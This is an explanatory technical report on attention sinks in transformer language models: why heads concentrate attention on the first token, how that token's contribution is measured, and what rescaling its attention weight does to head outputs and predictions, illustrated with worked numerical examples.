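# The First Token's Causal Influence on Attention and Next-Token Prediction in Transformer Language Models

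## What the first token is and what causal influence means here

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Almost all large language models today are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it can read. In many trained models, most of that attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which usually has no bearing on what the text is about. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, went to this token in a typical prompt. Whether so much attention changes what a model writes is a separate question, which researchers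 have tested by rescaling the attention, deleting the token or altering the information it carries. Their results are easy to misread without knowing what a head computes.

### Predicting the next token

Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text. It does this by maximising the sum of log p(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}) over the positions t of each training text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, note that this sum leaves out the first token, x_0, because the model's output at that position is a prediction of the second token. The first token therefore enters training only as context for later tokens.

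This report covers decoder-only transformers, which lack the separate encoder that the original transformer used for translation. For each token, the model keeps a running state, a vector that starts as a learned code for the token and that each layer adds to. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running state the residual stream and show that the heads in a layer operate independently, each adding its own output to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the last position into next-token probabilities. The first token can therefore affect the prediction only through attention heads, which carry information from it to later positions.

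### One attention head, step by step

Number the positions from 0, so that the first token stands at position 0. From the running state at each position i, a head computes three vectors by multiplying the state with three learned matrices: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value vector v_i. The query stands for what position i is looking for, and the key for what a position offers to be found by. To compare position i with an earlier position j, the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides it by the square root of their length d. The result is the attention logit:

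$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A function called the softmax then turns the logits into attention weights. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that every weight is positive and the weights sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=0}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Finally the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. This is the head output, which goes into the running state at position i:

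$$o_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

In practice, a further learned matrix maps the sum back to the size of the running state. Because that step is linear, the formulas here count it as part of the value vector. Queries and keys alone determine which positions a head reads from, and the value vectors determine what it reads there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are fully separable, and most confusions about the first token come from failing to distinguish them.

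Both sums stop at i because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the attention logits of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero. Without the mask, a position could attend to the token it is supposed to predict, and the model could learn to copy that token instead of predicting it from the preceding ones.

### What the mask does to the first token

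At position 0 the sum has a single term, so the weight α_00 is 1 whatever the logit, and the head output is v_0 (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026, *BOS Summary*). The same holds in every later layer, so the first token's state depends only on that token. Every later position can attend to the first token, but nothing in the rest of the prompt can change its state. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) offers this asymmetry as the reason the first token makes a natural anchor.

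Many models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, at position 0. Because the marker is always the same, its internal state is the same in every prompt, and its key and value vectors are in effect constants of the trained model. It therefore cannot carry information about the prompt. If the first token is an ordinary word instead, its state varies between prompts but still contains no information about later tokens. Both arrangements are common. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that open models follow no consistent practice and that pre-training with or without the marker made little difference. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the longer-trained pair of models scored 59.13% with the marker and 59.03% without it.

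A constant can still have effects. Separating the first token from the content tokens, meaning all the others, gives

$$o_i = \alpha_{i0}\, v_0 + (1-\alpha_{i0}) \sum_{j=1}^{i} \beta_{ij}\, v_j$$

where β_ij is token j's share of whatever attention the content tokens receive between them. The first token appears here twice. It adds its own value vector, and it determines how much weight remains for everything else. The second effect would persist even if v_0 were zero. And although a BOS token's key never changes, the queries that meet it do, so α_i0 can vary with the prompt even when v_0 cannot.

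### The attention sink

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a large attention weight regardless of its meaning. When the first four tokens were replaced with linebreaks, the model still attended heavily to those positions. Barbero and colleagues trace the observation to 2019, when researchers described "null attention" and, in the language model BERT, a "no-op". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if its weight is both high and out of proportion to the information it carries.

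The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first tokens are the easiest place for training to put this surplus weight, because nearly every later position can attend to them. Some heads fit this account closely. Elhage and colleagues describe "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When there is no earlier occurrence, they attend to the first token and do nothing. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the preceding token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. The BOS value vector was the shortest of those available to the head, so attending to it barely changed the running state.

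Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by training models with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and does not force the weights to sum to 1. No sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters, so they conclude that the softmax is at least part of the cause. The experiment does not show whether the surplus attention is useful. Barbero and colleagues think it limits over-mixing, the blending of token representations across layers until they become hard to tell apart.

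### Four quantities that are easily confused

Someone who speaks of the first token's influence may mean its attention weight, α_i0, which one can read straight off the model. Or they may mean its contribution to the head output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured contribution as the length of the weighted value vector, α_ij‖v_j‖, since a large weight on a very short vector adds next to nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take direction into account:

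$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij} v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

Like weights, these contributions sum to 1 across tokens, but a token's contribution is negative if its value vector points against the head output. Weight and contribution both describe a single run of the model, while the effects of changing the weight and of removing the token are differences between two runs.

The four can diverge widely, as a made-up prompt of three tokens, BOS, "Raining" and "?", shows. One head at the last position has attention logits of 2.77, 1.10 and 0 for these tokens. Their exponentials are 16, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The head's output has two coordinates, which add to the scores of two possible next tokens, "yes" and "no" respectively. The value vectors are (0, 0) for BOS, (4, 0) for "Raining" and (0, 4) for "?". The rest of the model favours "no" by 1 point.

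| | Weights on BOS, "Raining", "?" | Head output (yes, no) | Final lead of "yes" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (0.60, 0.20) | −0.60 | no |
| Half the weight on BOS, all weights renormalised to sum to 1 | 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 | (1.00, 0.33) | −0.33 | no |
| No BOS | none, 0.75, 0.25 | (3.00, 1.00) | +1.00 | yes |

BOS has by far the largest weight but contributes nothing to the head output. Halving its weight makes the output two-thirds larger without changing the prediction. Removing it makes the output five times as large and changes the prediction. But if all three value vectors were (4, 0), BOS would contribute 80% of the head output, yet neither halving its weight nor removing it would change that output, because any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector.

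For this head at this position, removing BOS is equivalent to setting its attention weight to zero. In a whole model the change is much larger, because every head in every layer loses the token at once and "Raining" becomes the first token, which can attend only to itself. If 80% of its attention previously went to BOS, its head output jumps from (0.8, 0) to (4, 0), and later layers compute their keys and value vectors from the altered state. Xiao and colleagues point out that a sink supplies much of the softmax denominator, so dropping it shifts the attention weights far from their normal range. A model that fails after the deletion may have lost something the token carried, or it may be running under conditions that did not occur in training.

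Small contributions can matter in real models as well. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector step by step towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose with every reduction, even though the vector was already short. They attribute the rise to the vector's direction, which is slightly opposed to the value vectors of the content tokens and cancels some of the noise that accumulates from many small attention weights.

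### Where the model attends and what it predicts

An experiment on the first token can measure two outcomes, how the attention heads at the last position spread their weights over the prompt and the next-token distribution. The change in the second row of the table clearly affects the attention weights but only slightly affects the next-token distribution. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, the probability of "yes" rises from 35% to 42%, so the model still answers "no". A study would detect this effect on the prediction by comparing probabilities, but not by counting changed answers.

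Kobayashi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that BERT's separator token receives very large attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects the words the model predicts. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is because the separator's vectors are short wherever its weights are large. (BERT fills in blanks and reads in both directions, so the parallel with the first token of a decoder-only model is loose.) Conversely, altering a value vector in the final layer changes the head output there, and perhaps the next token, without changing any attention weight in the model.

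### Intervention and correlation

Suppose a model errs more often when its last position attends heavily to the first token. The attention might cause the errors, or a lack of useful information in the prompt might cause both. The second explanation fits the usual account of the attention sink, in which heads attend to the first token when the prompt has no information they can use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation between A and B is consistent with A causing B or with something else causing both, and that intervening on A can distinguish the two. An intervention here is a deliberate change to one part of the model's computation, with the prompt held fixed and the rest left to run as usual. The causal effect is the resulting change in later attention or next-token probabilities.

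The first token is often a BOS token, it has the first position code, and the mask forces it to attend only to itself. These properties occur together in ordinary text, so observation alone can't show which of them produces the sink. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated them with interventions in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. When they swapped BOS with the sixteenth token, the two Llama models they tested kept strong sinks at the first position, but in Mistral-7B most of the sink moved with BOS. Giving the first token's key a random later position code barely weakened the sink in any of five models. Then, using text without BOS, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer, which never happens in an unmodified run. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads giving that token an average weight above 0.3 rose from 0.1% to 74%. The share also rose in the other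 models, least in Mistral-7B, from 4% to 15%.

In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, an intervention supports the claim that this change alters this behaviour on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the altered part is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to other prompts. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that changing one component at a time can miss interactions between components. For example, if altering one head moves an answer's score by 0.5, it may not do so once an earlier head has changed. They prove that, for some simplified connections between components, single changes cannot detect even a simple product interaction between the two. But when they directly tested a well-studied pair of heads in the small model GPT-2, altering the earlier head changed the later one's effect by only 2.62%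 of its typical size in the median run. Interactions matter for the first token because so many heads read it at once. Lowering its weight in one head, with all the others intact, may have a different effect from lowering it in every head together.

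## Measurements of attention weight and of what the first token contributes

The simplest evidence about the first token comes from running a trained model on ordinary text and recording its attention weights. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reports these weights for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. Heads in the earliest layers gave it little. Vig and Belinkov were studying whether attention follows grammar. They excluded attention to the first token, which they called "null attention", because other tokens seemed to attend to it by default when nothing else in the sentence was relevant.

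The same year, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) described a similar pattern in *What Does BERT Look At?*. In BERT, the favoured token is the separator that marks the end of each passage. Separators received over half the attention in layers 6 to 10, whereas an even spread would have given the two separators in a typical input about 1/64. At the separator's own position, heads gave more than 90% of their attention to separators, so the separator could hardly have been collecting much of a summary of the passage for other heads to use. In one head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending to the separator was probably a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, for cases where the head's function does not apply.

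### Counting heads and averaging weights

An average over the whole model hides differences between heads, so later studies often count heads instead. Gu and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the sink rate:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{i0}^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\right)$$

The inner sum averages one head's weight on the first token over all T positions of a text. The indicator **1** equals 1 if that average exceeds the threshold ε and 0 otherwise. The outer sums run over the H heads in each of L layers to give the sink rate, which is the proportion of all heads that exceed the threshold. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ε. The sink rate falls as texts get longer, and falls more steeply when ε is high, so they chose ε = 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens.

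Barbero and colleagues applied a much stricter threshold, 0.8, to three Llama 3.1 models, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. The sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, was 45.97% in the model with 8 billion parameters (8B), 73.49% at 70B and 78.29% at 405B. The figure of almost 80% for a typical 405B prompt is instead a share of attention weight, so the two numbers need not agree. With a sink rate of 78.29%, the first token's share of all attention could be anywhere from about 63% to 96%, depending on how far those heads exceed the threshold and how much attention the other heads give it.

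Barbero and colleagues argue that the rise in sink rate with model size supports their over-mixing theory, under which larger models need stronger sinks. But at a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues saw a rise with size in only one of the five model families they examined. The threshold may explain some of the disagreement, because at 0.3 the older Llama 3 8B already had a sink rate of 99.02%, which leaves larger models almost no room to score higher.

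One can also count how often the first token receives more weight than any other single token. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that this happened in 76% of head-position pairs in GPT-2 Medium, although the first token received only 52% of the attention. In other models the proportion reached 98%.

What the text is about matters little. Gu and colleagues compared 17 kinds of text and found negligible differences in the sink rate. Even strings of random tokens left it high, as these percentages at a threshold of 0.3 show:

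| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The zeros occur because Llama and Mistral models encode position only when comparing queries with keys. If every token is the same, every value vector is the same too, and so is their weighted average at every position. Nothing then distinguishes the first token from the rest, and the attention spreads out. GPT-2 adds a position code to each token at the start, which keeps the first one distinct.

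Khalil's *The Singular Anchor* found that GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models attend to the first token most in short texts and least in code. This need not contradict Gu and colleagues, because a head whose average weight on the first token drops from 0.9 to 0.5 still counts as a sink at a threshold of 0.3.

### The length of the value vector

These figures measure where heads attend, but not what information they take from those positions. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurement to five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. It divided the length of the first token's value vector by the typical length in the same head, and the median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every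 model.

Barbero and colleagues describe the Gemma 7B apostrophe head as an "if-else" statement. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's is the longest and the BOS token's is the shortest, so the head makes a large update only when the preceding token is an apostrophe.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) observed the same arrangement develop during training. They trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task in which the next token usually depends on the current one, but certain trigger tokens require the model to copy the token before them. The head learned to be active at triggers and dormant elsewhere, where it attended to the start token. After 1,000 training steps the model had almost no reducible error left, but the attention logits on the start token kept growing and the token's value vector kept shrinking, a process they call a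 "value-state drain".

Kobayashi and colleagues use the name norm-based analysis for measuring contribution as weight times length. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and the word "river" a weight of 0.1, and that their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The weighted vectors have lengths

$$0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 2 = 0.20$$

"River" contributes two and a half times as much as the first token, with an eighth of the attention weight. With these weights, the first token contributes less than "River" whenever its value vector is less than 12.5% as long. Some of the medians from Mudarisov and colleagues are above this threshold and others are below it. So the first token can still be the largest single contributor when its value vector is much shorter than usual, if its weight is large enough.

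In BERT, the separator's attention weight and the length of its vector tend to offset each other. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two across nearly 35 million measurements, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports the no-op reading of Clark and colleagues, who had inferred it mostly from the weights.

A value vector's length does not capture its direction. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of the content tokens in all five models, with median cosines of about −0.1 to −0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution measure accounts for direction. They tested it against simpler measures by ranking tokens under each one and setting the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero. In four models, predictions worsened most when they removed the tokens ranked highest by their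 measure, and least when they removed those with the largest raw attention weights. But they excluded sink tokens from the main test, because deleting them would have confounded the comparison. The result is good evidence that the measure identifies important content tokens, but much weaker evidence about the first token.

### Why the first token attracts attention

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are also unusually short, even though they produce large attention logits. The logit depends on the angle between query and key as well as on their lengths, and the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Gu and colleagues compare this key to a key bias, a fixed key built into the model that attracts attention regardless of the text.

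They tested the comparison by training models of about 60 million parameters with such a bias in every head. Each head had an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The sink moved entirely to the extra key, where the sink rate was 73.34%, while the rate on the first token fell from 18.18% to zero. The models predicted text as well as before. When the researchers replaced the zero vector with a long fixed one, the sink returned to the first token. The models evidently made use of a place to put attention that added almost nothing to the output.

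In larger models, the key's unusual direction comes from what Sun, Chen and colleagues called "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). These are single values in a token's running state with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 values qualified, and the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at the second layer and stayed nearly constant until the thirtieth.

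Each layer rescales every running state to a standard size before computing queries, keys and value vectors. If two coordinates are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others to almost nothing. The result is close to a fixed vector, whichever word was there, so the keys and value vectors computed from it hardly vary either. In a test sentence, Sun and colleagues found that the tokens with massive activations added nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position.

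*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the sudden appearance of massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the network's output contains them. Being in the first position is not always enough to trigger them. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B they appear on the first delimiter if the text has no BOS token, and at position 0 if BOS is there. This fits Kiya and colleagues' swapping experiment, in which most of Mistral-7B's sink followed BOS to its new position.

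### Why a small contribution can have a large effect

It would be natural to conclude from the short value vectors that the first token hardly matters. But the weight it takes is still withheld from the content tokens, whose weighted average value vector enters the head output multiplied by 1 − α_i0. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats this factor as an implicit gate. Substituting the softmax formula gives

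$$1-\alpha_{i0} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_{i0}-L_i}}, \qquad L_i = \log\sum_{j=1}^{i} e^{s_{ij}}$$

where L_i combines the logits of all the content tokens into one number. The first token's logit works as a threshold. Suppose it is 4. When the content tokens match the query poorly and L_i is 1, only 5% of their average value vector gets through. When one of them matches well and L_i rises to 7, 95% does. The apostrophe head behaves in this way, and an attention sink with a value vector of exactly zero would do the job just as well. Norm-based analysis would report its contribution as zero in both cases.

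The same difficulty affects the finding that changing the separator's attention weight hardly alters BERT's predictions. Clark and colleagues inferred this from how strongly BERT's training error responds to each attention weight. The response was very small for the separator from layer 5 onwards. However, their calculation varies one weight while holding the others fixed, which is impossible in a softmax because the weights must sum to 1. When the other weights are held fixed, a short value vector guarantees a small response, regardless of how much attention the separator takes from other tokens.

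Varying the logit instead lets the other weights adjust, but small changes can still understate the first token's effect. If the token has a zero value vector, a small change in its logit alters the head output in proportion to α_i0(1 − α_i0). At a weight of 0.98 that product is about 0.02, so the head looks insensitive, even though removing the token would multiply the head's output by 50.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how much the first token can affect a whole model. In Llama 2 13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, in two coordinates. Setting those two numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 71.94% to 37.50%. Setting them to their average over 100 other texts left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.92%, so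 performance evidently depends on the two numbers but not on how they vary from one text to another. Zeroing them changes both the first token's key and its value vector, so the collapse could come from losing the gate, the small constant vector that the token adds, or both.

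## The arithmetic of rescaling attention to the first token

Rescaling is narrower than zeroing the massive activations because it changes only the first token's attention weight. *ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies that weight by a factor γ, renormalises, and reports higher accuracy on a range of tasks. A short calculation shows that the edit does less within a single head than the paper's description suggests.

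### The formula and an example

Take one head at one position, and write a_j for the weight it gives to token j. Multiplying a_0 by γ leaves weights that add up to γa_0 + (1 − a_0), which is the same as

$$D = 1 + (\gamma - 1)\,a_0$$

Dividing every weight by D makes them sum to 1 again:

$$a_0' = \frac{\gamma a_0}{D}, \qquad a_j' = \frac{a_j}{D} \quad \text{for } j \ge 1$$

Multiplying the first token's attention weight by γ and renormalising is identical to adding ln γ to its logit before the softmax, because each weight is proportional to e raised to the token's logit, and γ times e^{s_0} equals e^{s_0 + ln γ}. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, state the general rule that adding a constant c to any set of logits multiplies their softmax numerators by e^c. Su and colleagues describe ZeroTuning this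 way, as a bias on a single logit.

Suppose a head gives the first token 0.8 of its attention and three content tokens 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04.

| | First token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| Unedited (γ = 1) | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| γ = 2 | 0.889 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.022 |

A γ of 0.5 halves the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, but the weight falls by less than half, from 0.8 to about 0.67, because renormalising reverses much of the cut. Halving the weight to 0.4 would require a γ of one-sixth.

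### Sharpening and flattening

In all three rows, the content tokens divide their part of the attention 50:30:20. Han and colleagues show that rescaling preserves these proportions and divides the gaps between the content tokens' weights by D. In the example, the gap between tokens 1 and 2 is 0.04 before the edit, 0.067 at γ = 0.5 and 0.022 at γ = 2. They call a γ below 1 "sharpening" because it widens the gaps, and a γ above 1 "flattening" because it narrows them.

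These words are misleading, because multiplying every content weight by the same factor widens the gaps between them but doesn't change the shape of their distribution. Entropy, the usual measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, is 1.49 bits for the content shares in every row. Over all four tokens, it rises from 1.02 to 1.41 bits at γ = 0.5 and falls to 0.67 bits at γ = 2. In this example, then, the "sharpening" setting (γ = 0.5) spreads the head's attention more evenly over the whole prompt.

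Sharpening attention among the content tokens requires multiplying their logits by a number above 1. Doubling the logits in the example would change the shares from 50:30:20 to about 66:24:11. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) discusses one such method, LogN scaling, which lowers the entropy of attention to keep attention from becoming more diffuse as the prompt grows.

Han and colleagues suggest that a larger γ improves sentiment classification by making the model rely less on misleading local cues, and that a smaller γ helps it find the passage that answers a question. Neither can happen within the edited head, because rescaling doesn't change how the content attention is divided: a misleading word that had half of it still has half. If their explanation is right, the change of focus must come from the balance between heads or from later layers.

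### What happens to the head output

Let r be the weighted average value vector of the content tokens. Rescaling leaves their shares alone, so it leaves r alone as well. The head output is a_0v_0 + (1 − a_0)r before the edit and a_0′v_0 + (1 − a_0′)r after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$o' - o = (a_0' - a_0)(v_0 - r)$$

Rescaling can therefore only move the head output along the straight line between v_0 and r, regardless of prompt length. The output approaches r as γ approaches 0, and v_0 as γ grows very large.

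When v_0 is close to zero, as it is in many heads with strong sinks, the new output is the old one divided by D, so rescaling changes the output's size but not its direction. In the "Raining?" example, where a_0 was 0.8, a γ of 0.5 made the output two-thirds larger. A γ of 2 would shrink it to 0.56 times its original size.

The factor that scales the other tokens' weights is the implicit gate described earlier, with its threshold moved by ln γ. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves an exact version for heads whose sink is a learned number added to the softmax denominator, with no associated token or value vector. Adding this number multiplies every token's weight by the same gate, so their ranking doesn't change.

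A γ below 1 lowers the threshold, which proportionally raises the head's output most at positions where the head would otherwise have added almost nothing. With the first token's logit at 4, as in the earlier example, halving its weight before renormalising lowers the threshold to 3.31. Where the content tokens match the query poorly, their share of attention rises from 4.7% to 9.1%, which nearly doubles the head's output. Where one of them matches well, their share rises from 95.3% to 97.6%, and the output hardly changes.

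All this depends on v_0 being small. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains why v_0 should be small in a head that uses its sink to do nothing. If nearly all the head's weight is on the first token, its output is close to v_0, so the output can be negligible only if v_0 is small. This argument doesn't apply to a head that gives the first token a moderate weight.

An experiment in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* fits this limit. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero in the open model Qwen3-8B. Zeroing it only in heads whose average weight on that token was above 0.75 changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 75.42% to 75.46%. Zeroing it in every head lowered the score to 50.27%, and lowered the larger Qwen3-14B's score by about four points. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing all heads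 negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the 25-point drop in Qwen3-8B.

If v_0 is short but not zero, rescaling changes the output's direction as well as its length. Suppose a_0 is again 0.8, and v_0 is a fifth as long as r and at right angles to it. In units of r's length, the first token contributes 0.16 to the output and the content tokens contribute 0.20. At γ = 0.5, these contributions become 0.13 and 0.33, so the output is 1.4 times as long as before and points about 17 degrees closer to r.

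### Why a large weight gives more leverage

Han and colleagues argue that the first token is a good place to intervene because its weight is so large. They prove that for a fixed γ, the change in the gap between two content tokens grows with a_0. The proof holds the original gap constant while a_0 increases. In a real head the two are linked, because a larger a_0 leaves less attention for the content tokens to differ over. If their shares stay constant instead, the result depends on whether one measures the change in proportion or in absolute terms:

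| First token's weight | Content weight before | Content weight at γ = 0.5 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 1.11 | 0.089 |
| 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.571 | 1.43 | 0.171 |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 1.67 | 0.133 |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 1.96 | 0.019 |

The ratio rises with a_0 towards a ceiling of 1/γ. The difference is greatest at a_0 = 1/(1 + √γ), which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.5, and falls towards zero as a_0 approaches 0 or 1. At the same γ, a head that gives the first token 98% of its attention nearly doubles its output, but that output was close to zero, so the difference is small. Heads add their outputs to the running state, so the difference is a better guide than the ratio to how much editing one head can disturb the rest of the model. Other things being equal, the difference is largest for heads with an intermediate weight on the first token.

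Because of attention sinks, rescaling attention to the first token still changes the other weights far more than rescaling attention to an ordinary token does. Halving the odds of a token with a weight of 0.01, for example, raises all the other weights by only about half a percent.

### How later attention and predictions can change order

A model sums the outputs of many heads, and the same γ changes each head's total weight on content tokens by a different proportion. Suppose that head A gives weights of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 to the first token and content tokens 1 and 2, and head B gives them 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47. Averaged over the two heads, content token 1 gets slightly more weight than content token 2, 0.255 against 0.245. At γ = 2 the averages are 0.188 and 0.201, so the order reverses. Neither head ranks the two tokens differently than before, but head A, which gives more weight to content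 token 1, has lost a larger share of its content weight. Someone looking only at attention averaged over heads could mistake this for a change in how the heads rank the tokens.

In the next layer, even a single head can change its ranking, because the model computes that layer's queries, keys and value vectors from running states that now include the edited outputs. Suppose the last position's state is (1, 0) before the edited head adds its output, v_0 is zero and r is (0, 4). With a_0 at 0.8, the head adds (0, 0.8). A later head uses the resulting state, (1, 0.8), directly as its query and compares it with two content tokens whose keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products are 1 and 0.8, so the first content token receives more attention. At γ = 0.5, the earlier head adds (0, 1.33) and the dot products become 1 and 1.33, so the second content token receives more. In a real model the keys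 would change too, at every position except the first, whose weight on itself is 1 whatever γ is.

The prediction can change without any reordering of attention. In the "Raining?" example, a γ below 0.25 makes the head's output large enough to turn "no" into "yes", although "Raining" receives three times as much weight as "?" whatever the value of γ.

Han and colleagues contrast this rescaling with temperature, a setting that divides all the final scores by one number before the model picks a token. Dividing keeps the scores in the same order, whereas rescaling attention produces new scores and can change their order. For the review sentence "a good piece of work more often than not", which is labelled positive, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's most probable answer was "neutral", which was not a permitted answer. As γ rose, the most probable answer became "negative" and then "positive".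 In another sentence, raising γ at first increased the model's confidence in its wrong answer before reversing that answer. The prediction can therefore change direction as γ rises, even though the attention weights within a single head move steadily in one direction.

### Scaling the key instead of the weight

Some fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never make the full set of weights available, which leaves nothing to multiply. For these, Han and colleagues scale the first token's key by γ. They treat this as an alternative with similar effects within a suitable range, but the arithmetic is different. The logit is proportional to the key, so it changes from s_0 to γs_0. This has the same effect as multiplying the weight by

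$$e^{(\gamma - 1)s_0}$$

and renormalising. The factor is exponential in γ, which Han and colleagues offer as the reason accuracy fell sharply when they scaled the key too far in either direction.

Their analysis of a large γ assumes that the logit is positive. It need not be, even for a token with a large weight, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A first token with a logit of −4 dominates if the others are low enough. The table gives the new weight of a first token that starts at 0.80:

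| γ | Weight multiplied by γ | Key scaled, logit 4 | Key scaled, logit −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.351 | 0.967 |
| 1.5 | 0.857 | 0.967 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.995 | 0.068 |

Shrinking the key increases attention to the first token when the token's logit is negative, and scaling the key has no effect when the logit is zero. The logit also varies between queries, so a single scaling of the key is equivalent to a different γ at each position. Adding ln γ to the logit avoids these problems. Han and colleagues also mention scaling the query, but that multiplies every logit at the position and changes the ratios among the content tokens' weights, whereas rescaling the first token's weight preserves them.

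### Methods that choose where the weight goes

Rescaling divides the freed attention among the content tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also scale the first token's weight in *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias*, with a focus on long texts. Most other methods of reweighting attention favour particular tokens.

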